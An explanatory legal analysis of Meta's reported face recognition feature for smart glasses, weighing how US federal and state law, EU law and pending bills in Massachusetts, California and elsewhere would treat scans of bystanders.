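On 17 March 2026, Democratic senators Ed Markey, Ron Wyden and Jeff Merkley asked Mark Zuckerberg how Meta would get consent from the wearer and from everyone whose face the glasses might scan. They also asked how long Meta would keep the data and whether it would compare faces with photos from Facebook and Instagram, according to Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*. The questions published by the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) include whether bystanders could have their biometric data deleted, whether Meta would share results with law enforcement, and whether wearers could build their own gallery by uploading photos of people they know.

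The senators asked for answers by 6 April, but no public reply from Meta has turned up. Meta did not have to reply, because three senators from the minority party cannot compel a company to produce documents the way a Senate committee can. EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026) rightly treated the letter as a sign that Meta had failed to avoid attention, but that attention did not oblige Meta to act.

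In June, after Meta removed the NameTag code from its app, EFF argued that people cannot rely on the "good will" of large technology companies and need privacy laws that they can enforce in court themselves. A law would also bind Meta's competitors. If Meta alone promised to give up face recognition, Google, Apple and Snap could still sell it, which gives Meta a good reason not to promise. In April, Meta defended itself by saying that its competitors offered such a product and it did not, which is also a fairly good argument for a rule that applies to everyone.

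### EPIC's appeal to the regulators

In February, EPIC asked the FTC and nine states to use existing laws to keep Name Tag off the market. It called the privacy risks of the current glasses "apparently unlawful", because wearers can record people covertly, with only a small, easily hidden light as a warning.

The FTC can act against a business practice as unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
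2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The second condition is the easiest to meet, since nobody can avoid a scan they don't notice. The first is harder to meet before a launch. The FTC doesn't have to wait for an injury, but it would need evidence that one was likely, and there is little evidence for several of the dangers. The third depends on whose faces are in the gallery. Searching public accounts would add little benefit for blind users and help stalkers a lot, whereas a gallery of people the wearer has met might well pass the test.

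Meta could object that bystanders are not its consumers. The FTC faced a similar issue with makers of stalkerware, apps that secretly monitor someone else's phone. In 2021 it banned one maker, SpyFone, from the surveillance business, even though the people harmed were those being monitored, not SpyFone's customers. This precedent helps EPIC but doesn't settle the matter, because glasses have many more innocent uses than stalkerware.

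The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice, but it can seek fines if the company breaks an existing order. Meta's 2019 settlement led to such an order, which requires Meta to get users' express consent before using face recognition in ways that go materially beyond what it has told them. This requirement protects users but not bystanders, such as a passenger sitting across the aisle from someone wearing the glasses.

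State law is more specific. Eight of the nine states require consent before a company processes biometric data that identifies someone. The ninth, California, lets residents limit how a company uses that data. All nine leave enforcement to public authorities. Neither the FTC nor any of the nine states appears to have announced action over Name Tag, but regulators often investigate in private, so one of them may have questioned Meta.

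### Illinois and Texas

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) is the law Meta has most reason to fear. Under BIPA, a private entity may not "collect, capture, purchase, receive through trade, or otherwise obtain" a scan of someone's face geometry without first telling the person in writing what the scan is for and how long it will be stored and used. The person must also agree in writing, which since 2024 can be done electronically. Someone walking past a pair of glasses could not receive that notice or give that consent.

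Anyone whose rights are violated can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, or for their actual losses if these are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they do not have to show further harm. In 2023 it ruled that each scan was a separate violation. The defendant in that case, the fast-food chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion for scanning their fingerprints. Legislators responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one award of damages from the same company for repeated scans of the same kind.

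If Meta were liable for scanning 10,000 people in Chicago five times each, damages under the 2023 ruling could have reached $50 million for negligence or $250 million for recklessness. Since the amendment, the limits are $10 million and $50 million. The amendment makes less difference to Name Tag than to a time clock, because a time clock scans the same few people every day, while glasses keep scanning new people. If a million people could bring claims, damages would come to $1 billion even at the negligence rate.

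The Texas statute also requires notice and consent before anyone captures a record of face geometry for a commercial purpose. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue, so a person scanned in Texas would depend on that office to act. It could plausibly act against Meta, whose 2024 payment to Texas was then the largest privacy settlement any state had obtained from a company, according to Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by a law firm that is suing Meta in a separate case.

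A change to the Texas law, in effect since January 2026, may matter for galleries. Under the change, a photo's presence on the internet does not by itself count as consent unless the person shown made it public. Meta could argue that people who post their own faces on a public Instagram account have therefore agreed to a faceprint. That argument seems weak, since the law still requires notice.

### A stranger scanned in Chicago

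A woman wearing Meta's glasses looks at a man on a train in Chicago. Her phone computes his faceprint, compares it with a gallery and gives her his name. Nothing goes to Meta's servers. Did Meta collect his faceprint, or did she?

Meta's best answer comes from *Barnett v. Apple*, which an Illinois appeals court decided in 2022. The plaintiffs had unlocked their phones and computers with their faces and fingerprints. The court held that Apple had neither possessed nor collected the data, because it stayed on devices the users controlled. Meta would make the same argument about the data on the woman's phone.

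But the people in *Barnett* chose to scan themselves and could delete the data, while the man on the train has no say in being scanned and can't delete the data. A federal judge in southern Illinois had earlier allowed a case closer to the man's, *Hazlitt v. Apple*, to proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that Apple kept control of software that grouped the faces in people's photo libraries, because users could not turn the scanning off. That was an early ruling on the plaintiffs' allegations, so it did not establish that Apple broke the law.

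How much control Meta kept would therefore matter a great deal. In the NameTag code, Meta supplied the models, set the phone to keep unrecognised faces, and could fill the gallery remotely. *Hazlitt* would be the better comparison if the wearer could not change any of that, and *Barnett* would be better if she switched the feature on, added each person herself and could delete everything.

Meta's second defence is that some faceprints fall outside the act. Biometric Update's *Meta scores biometric privacy lawsuit win over Facebook non-users* describes a 2024 federal appeals court ruling for Meta in a case brought on behalf of people without Facebook accounts. Facebook's old tagging system computed a "face signature" for every face in a photo to check for a match with the uploader's friends. The court held that non-users' signatures were not biometric identifiers, because they could not identify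 anyone.

The glasses would do nearly the same thing to a stranger who is not in the gallery. The ruling does not bind courts in Illinois, and its reasoning is weaker when the phone keeps the faceprint, because a saved faceprint can identify someone as soon as the same software processes a named photo of him. The ruling would not help Meta with the man on the train, because the software did identify him.

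He could also sue the wearer. BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals, and the act has no general exception for personal use. In practice, he would have to notice the glasses, find out who she was and hire a lawyer to recover perhaps $1,000. If courts treated wearers as the collectors, the 2024 limit would apply to each wearer separately. Ten wearers could then owe him ten payments, though he would be unlikely to receive any of them.

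His strongest claim may be that somebody put his faceprint in the gallery, rather than anything about the scan on the train. The phone could name him only because his faceprint was already there.

| What happened | Whom he could sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Meta computed his faceprint from Instagram photos on its own servers | Meta | Meta may say he agreed to it in its terms |
| The wearer added him after they met | The wearer, and perhaps Meta | *Barnett*, if the wearer controlled the gallery |
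| He was not in the gallery, and the phone kept his face | The wearer, and perhaps Meta | *Barnett*, and the 2024 ruling on non-users |
| He was not in the gallery, and the phone deleted his faceprint at once | Probably nobody with success | Both rulings, and no record of the scan |
| The phone sent his name to Meta after a match | Meta | Whether a name obtained this way counts as biometric information |

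So matching on the phone would protect Meta from some claims, but not from those over a gallery it had built itself. Its terms of service might not protect it from those claims either. In February 2026 an Illinois federal judge refused to let Meta avoid BIPA by relying on California law, which she considered an inferior substitute, according to Law360's *Hartman et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. That case concerned Messenger users, whereas someone with no account would not have accepted Meta's terms.

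In September, two parents and their children brought a class action over NameTag that avoids the question of the phone. It alleges that Meta used photos from Facebook and Instagram to train and test the system, which would have happened on Meta's own computers. The 66-page complaint covers both users and non-users, according to Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026). It also concerns Meta's image generators Emu and Muse Image, according to a press release in the Orange Leader. The plaintiffs still have to prove that Meta used the photos this way and that the training involved biometric identifiers as Illinois defines them.

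In a class action on behalf of bystanders, it would be hard to establish who belonged to the class, and Meta's privacy protections would make it harder. If phones deleted unmatched faceprints immediately, nobody would have a list of the people scanned.

Even with these doubts, BIPA has kept products and features out of Illinois. Google's Nest cameras do not offer familiar-face alerts there, and Sony did not sell its Aibo robot dog in the state because the dog recognises people. Amazon left out both Illinois and Texas when it added face recognition to Ring doorbells in 2025. Meta would quite possibly do the same with Name Tag, which would protect people in Chicago without a lawsuit, but not people across the border in Indiana.

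### If the train were in Berlin

European law addresses more directly who is responsible. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, and the obvious exception is explicit consent. The duty falls on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. Two parties can be controllers jointly, and the EU's highest court held in 2018 that a joint controller need not have access to the data. Meta therefore could not avoid responsibility merely because the faceprint never left the phone.

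The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this exemption did not apply to a home security camera pointed at a public street, so it probably would not apply to a wearer who identifies passengers on a train either. According to the regulation's preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household data processing.

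Meta might also invoke another of the exceptions by arguing that people with public accounts have made their faces public. Regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands did not accept public photos as a justification when they fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face search engine from online photos. Someone who posts a holiday photo has published the photo, not the faceprint a company later makes from it.

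The EU's AI Act would add less than people often suppose. According to Enjuris, a legal information site, it classifies real-time biometric identification in public spaces as high-risk. That is roughly right for private companies, which would have to assess risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The Act bans real-time identification in public only for law enforcement, with exceptions. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

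The act also bans creating or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. This ban has been in force since February 2025 and could matter more. A gallery of every public Instagram account would look a lot like such a database. Meta could reply that it already holds those photos and doesn't need to scrape them, but it is uncertain whether that argument would work.

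EU law as written would prohibit Name Tag unless bystanders agreed to it, which is consistent with Virkkunen's confidence that existing rules are adequate. The five governments that asked for a common position may have been more worried about who would enforce those rules.

### The Massachusetts bill

The ACLU of Massachusetts says the Massachusetts Consumer Data Privacy Act (H.4746) would prohibit the data collection that Name Tag needs. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act establishing the Massachusetts consumer data privacy act* (2025) mostly supports this. A company could collect or process sensitive data, including biometric data, only if this was "strictly necessary" to provide a product requested by the person the data is about. A stranger on a train has not requested a product, so a company could not justify scanning him.

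Several of the definitions also suit a case like his better than the Illinois ones do:

- Data computed from a photo or video counts as biometric if someone generated it to identify a specific person, which should cover a faceprint that a phone compares with a gallery.
- Biometric data never counts as publicly available information, so posting a photo on Instagram would not remove the protection.
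- A controller is anyone who determines, "alone or jointly with others", the purpose and means of processing. That describes Meta even if the matching happens on a phone.

The wearer would usually be exempt, because the bill does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activities". That exemption seems sensible for someone who looks up a fellow guest at a party, but it would also cover a stalker who built his own system.

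The bill has a weakness that the ACLU's page does not mention. One of its exceptions lets companies use data to supply or improve something "specifically requested by the consumer", but does not say that the consumer must be the person the data is about. Meta could argue that the wearer had requested Name Tag and that scanning faces was strictly necessary to provide it. The company would have to prove that the exception applied, and a court might reject the argument because it would defeat the main rule. Legislators could easily fix this by repeating a few words from the main rule in the exception.

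Companies would also have to assess the risks before processing sensitive data, send the attorney general a report within 30 days of finishing the assessment, and publish a summary. If this had been the law in early 2026, people might have learned about NameTag from Meta rather than from WIRED.

The bill would make a violation an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, Chapter 93A. Only the attorney general could sue most companies, for up to $5,000 per violation. Individuals could also sue "large data holders", which almost certainly include Meta. The bill defines these as companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million and data on more than 2 million consumers, or sensitive data on more than 200,000.

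These private suits would be a much smaller threat than those in Illinois. Chapter 93A guarantees a successful plaintiff a minimum of only $25, although courts can double or triple the award for a wilful violation and add lawyers' fees. Massachusetts courts also expect plaintiffs to show some harm beyond the violation itself, which a person scanned on a train might struggle to do. For 10,000 bystanders, the minimum would total $250,000, compared with at least $10 million in Illinois.

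The text also appears to contain a drafting error. A court can suspend a company that flagrantly and repeatedly breaks the law, but only in lawsuits under a clause about companies other than large data holders. Read literally, the provision would let a court bar a medium-sized firm from Massachusetts but not Meta.

H.4746 has not moved since 17 November 2025, when a committee sent it to the House Ways and Means Committee, according to BillTrack50. WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026) reported that the House instead passed a redraft by 146 votes to 0 on 4 June 2026. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Text of House amendments to the Senate Bill* (2026) lists the redraft as H.5479. The Senate had passed its own bill, S.2619, by 40 to 0 in September 2025, and a committee of three members from each chamber has to reconcile the two.

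The choice between the Senate and House bills matters for Name Tag. The Senate bill keeps the "strictly necessary" rule but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The House bill lets people sue large data holders but relies more on consent, and would let companies sell some sensitive data if the consumer agrees, as CommonWealth Beacon reported. EPIC and Consumer Reports (2026) urged the committee to combine the Senate's rule with the House's right to sue. A compromise could as easily combine the weaker parts of each bill, the House's reliance on consent and the Senate's enforcement by the attorney general.

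No final law had emerged by the start of December. In October, Suresh was still urging legislators to include private lawsuits (*To maximize consumer protection*, 2026). The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) recorded no roll-call votes in either chamber in the last full week of November, and the ACLU of Massachusetts' campaign page *Lawmakers should finish what they started* describes the text as still being finalised. If the bill does not pass before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again with a new one.

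### Bills about the glasses themselves

Other state proposals in 2026 dealt with smart glasses directly, but mostly with recording. California's SB 1130, which went furthest, would prohibit wearers from capturing sound or video of people without their explicit consent where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. It would also require an indicator during recording and prohibit disabling it, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1130* (2026).

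The California Legislature's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026), an analysis prepared for an April hearing, cited Meta's reported face recognition plan as background. But the bill would have little effect on the use of Name Tag on a train or a street, where courts seldom recognise an expectation of privacy. Its main effect there might come from its provision on the indicator, if a court decided that scanning faces counted as capturing video.

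The Senate passed SB 1130 by 30 votes to 8, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026), and the bill later reached the governor. GovBuddy's 1 October entry describes what the bill "would" do, so it is unclear from that entry whether he signed it.

In Pennsylvania, House Bill 2603 would require a visible recording indicator on all smart glasses, as SlashGear's *New Proposed Law Aims To Put A Recording Light* reported. Its sponsor, Joe Ciresi, named real-time face recognition as one of the dangers, according to Virtual Reality News. But the light would show a passenger only that the camera was on. A Louisiana bill would require wearers to notify the people they record, according to WBRZ's *Smart glasses could be restricted with proposed law*.

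The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Biometrics / Facial Recognition* describes a New York City bill, Intro 213-2026, that would stop shops, restaurants and other places open to the public from using biometric recognition to identify customers. The bill apparently would not stop a customer from using Meta's glasses to identify people there. No federal bill aimed specifically at face recognition in consumer glasses has turned up.

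### What the industry says

Two trade associations, the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued against the Massachusetts bills in July. Together they represent over 400 companies, and Meta is a member of the CCIA. The main objections in their *Comments on the Committee of Conference on the Disagreeing Votes* (2026) apply to the glasses, which the document does not discuss.

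The associations argue that private lawsuits reward technical claims, produce inconsistent rulings and make companies spend money on lawyers that they could have spent on privacy. An attorney general can concentrate on the worst conduct. Experience in Illinois gives the associations some support. Many cases there have concerned employers' time clocks, and White Castle faced potential damages far out of proportion to any harm to its workers.

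EPIC and Consumer Reports reply that one case against a large technology company would occupy the attorney general's whole privacy division for years. They also point to Clearview AI, which agreed to stop selling its face database to private companies after the ACLU sued under the Illinois act. But public enforcement can also work. The Texas attorney general, acting alone, got more than twice as much from Meta as the Illinois plaintiffs did, though he sued only after the shutdown, whereas they sued in 2015.

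The associations' second objection is to the "strictly necessary" rule, which they warn could prohibit debugging, fraud prevention and accessibility work. They also argue that forbidding a use to which someone has consented does not improve privacy. EPIC and Consumer Reports think consent has failed because companies demand it as a condition of using an app. Both arguments about consent apply to customers who see a screen and tap a button, not to bystanders, who never see the screen. For bystanders, the choice is between prohibiting the scan and permitting it without their agreement.

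Legal limits also face a First Amendment objection. People generally have a right to film in public, and the associations warn of disputes over limits on using public information. Clearview made a similar argument in the ACLU's case, but in 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit on that ground. She found that the First Amendment gave the company's activity some protection, but that the state could still require consent for faceprints. Other courts could disagree, particularly about a complete ban.

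The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* makes the free-market case that rules written in advance could hold back useful products. Legislators know little about what Meta would release, but they know that any version must compute a faceprint for each face it checks. A rule about that step would not depend on the product's other details.

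### A ban, an opt-in or a right to sue

The effect of an opt-in rule depends on whose consent the law requires. Requiring consent from everyone scanned amounts to a ban in any public place, while requiring it only from the people in the gallery leaves most of the feature intact.

| Rule | Search of public accounts | Gallery of people the wearer has met | Aid for blind users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on face recognition in consumer glasses | Illegal | Illegal | Illegal unless the law makes an exception |
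| Consent from everyone scanned | Illegal in practice | Illegal in practice in public | Usable only where everyone present has agreed, such as at home |
| Consent from everyone in the gallery | Limited to people who opt in | Legal for those who agree | Legal, but could not warn a wearer about an abuser who refused |

A private right of action is not in the table because it determines who can enforce a rule, not what the rule permits. Adding one would make each rule in the table more effective against Meta, but it could also deter small makers of aids for blind people, who could not afford one large lawsuit. The Massachusetts approach would mostly avoid that by allowing private suits only against companies as big as Meta, though Microsoft, which makes Seeing AI, could also be sued.

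The strictest rules are hardest on blind users. Under H.4746, a blind woman's friends could ask to be in her gallery, but strangers standing beside them could not, and her glasses would have to scan both. The bill has no exception for disability, so the trade associations' warning about accessibility is fair. In California, an earlier version of SB 1130, which concerns recording, exempted hearing aids and communication devices when people used them to overcome an impairment, according to the California Legislature. It did not mention aids for blind people.

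A law could protect strangers without taking the aid away from blind users by treating the momentary scan and the gallery differently. It could allow a device to compute a stranger's faceprint if the device deleted it at once and sent it nowhere. It could require consent from the people in the gallery, but let certified blind users add someone without consent to protect themselves. Meta could then search public accounts only for people who had opted in, and could not keep unrecognised faces for later. The April groups would probably call this an incremental safeguard, but Meta could not change it with a software update, as it could a setting in its app.
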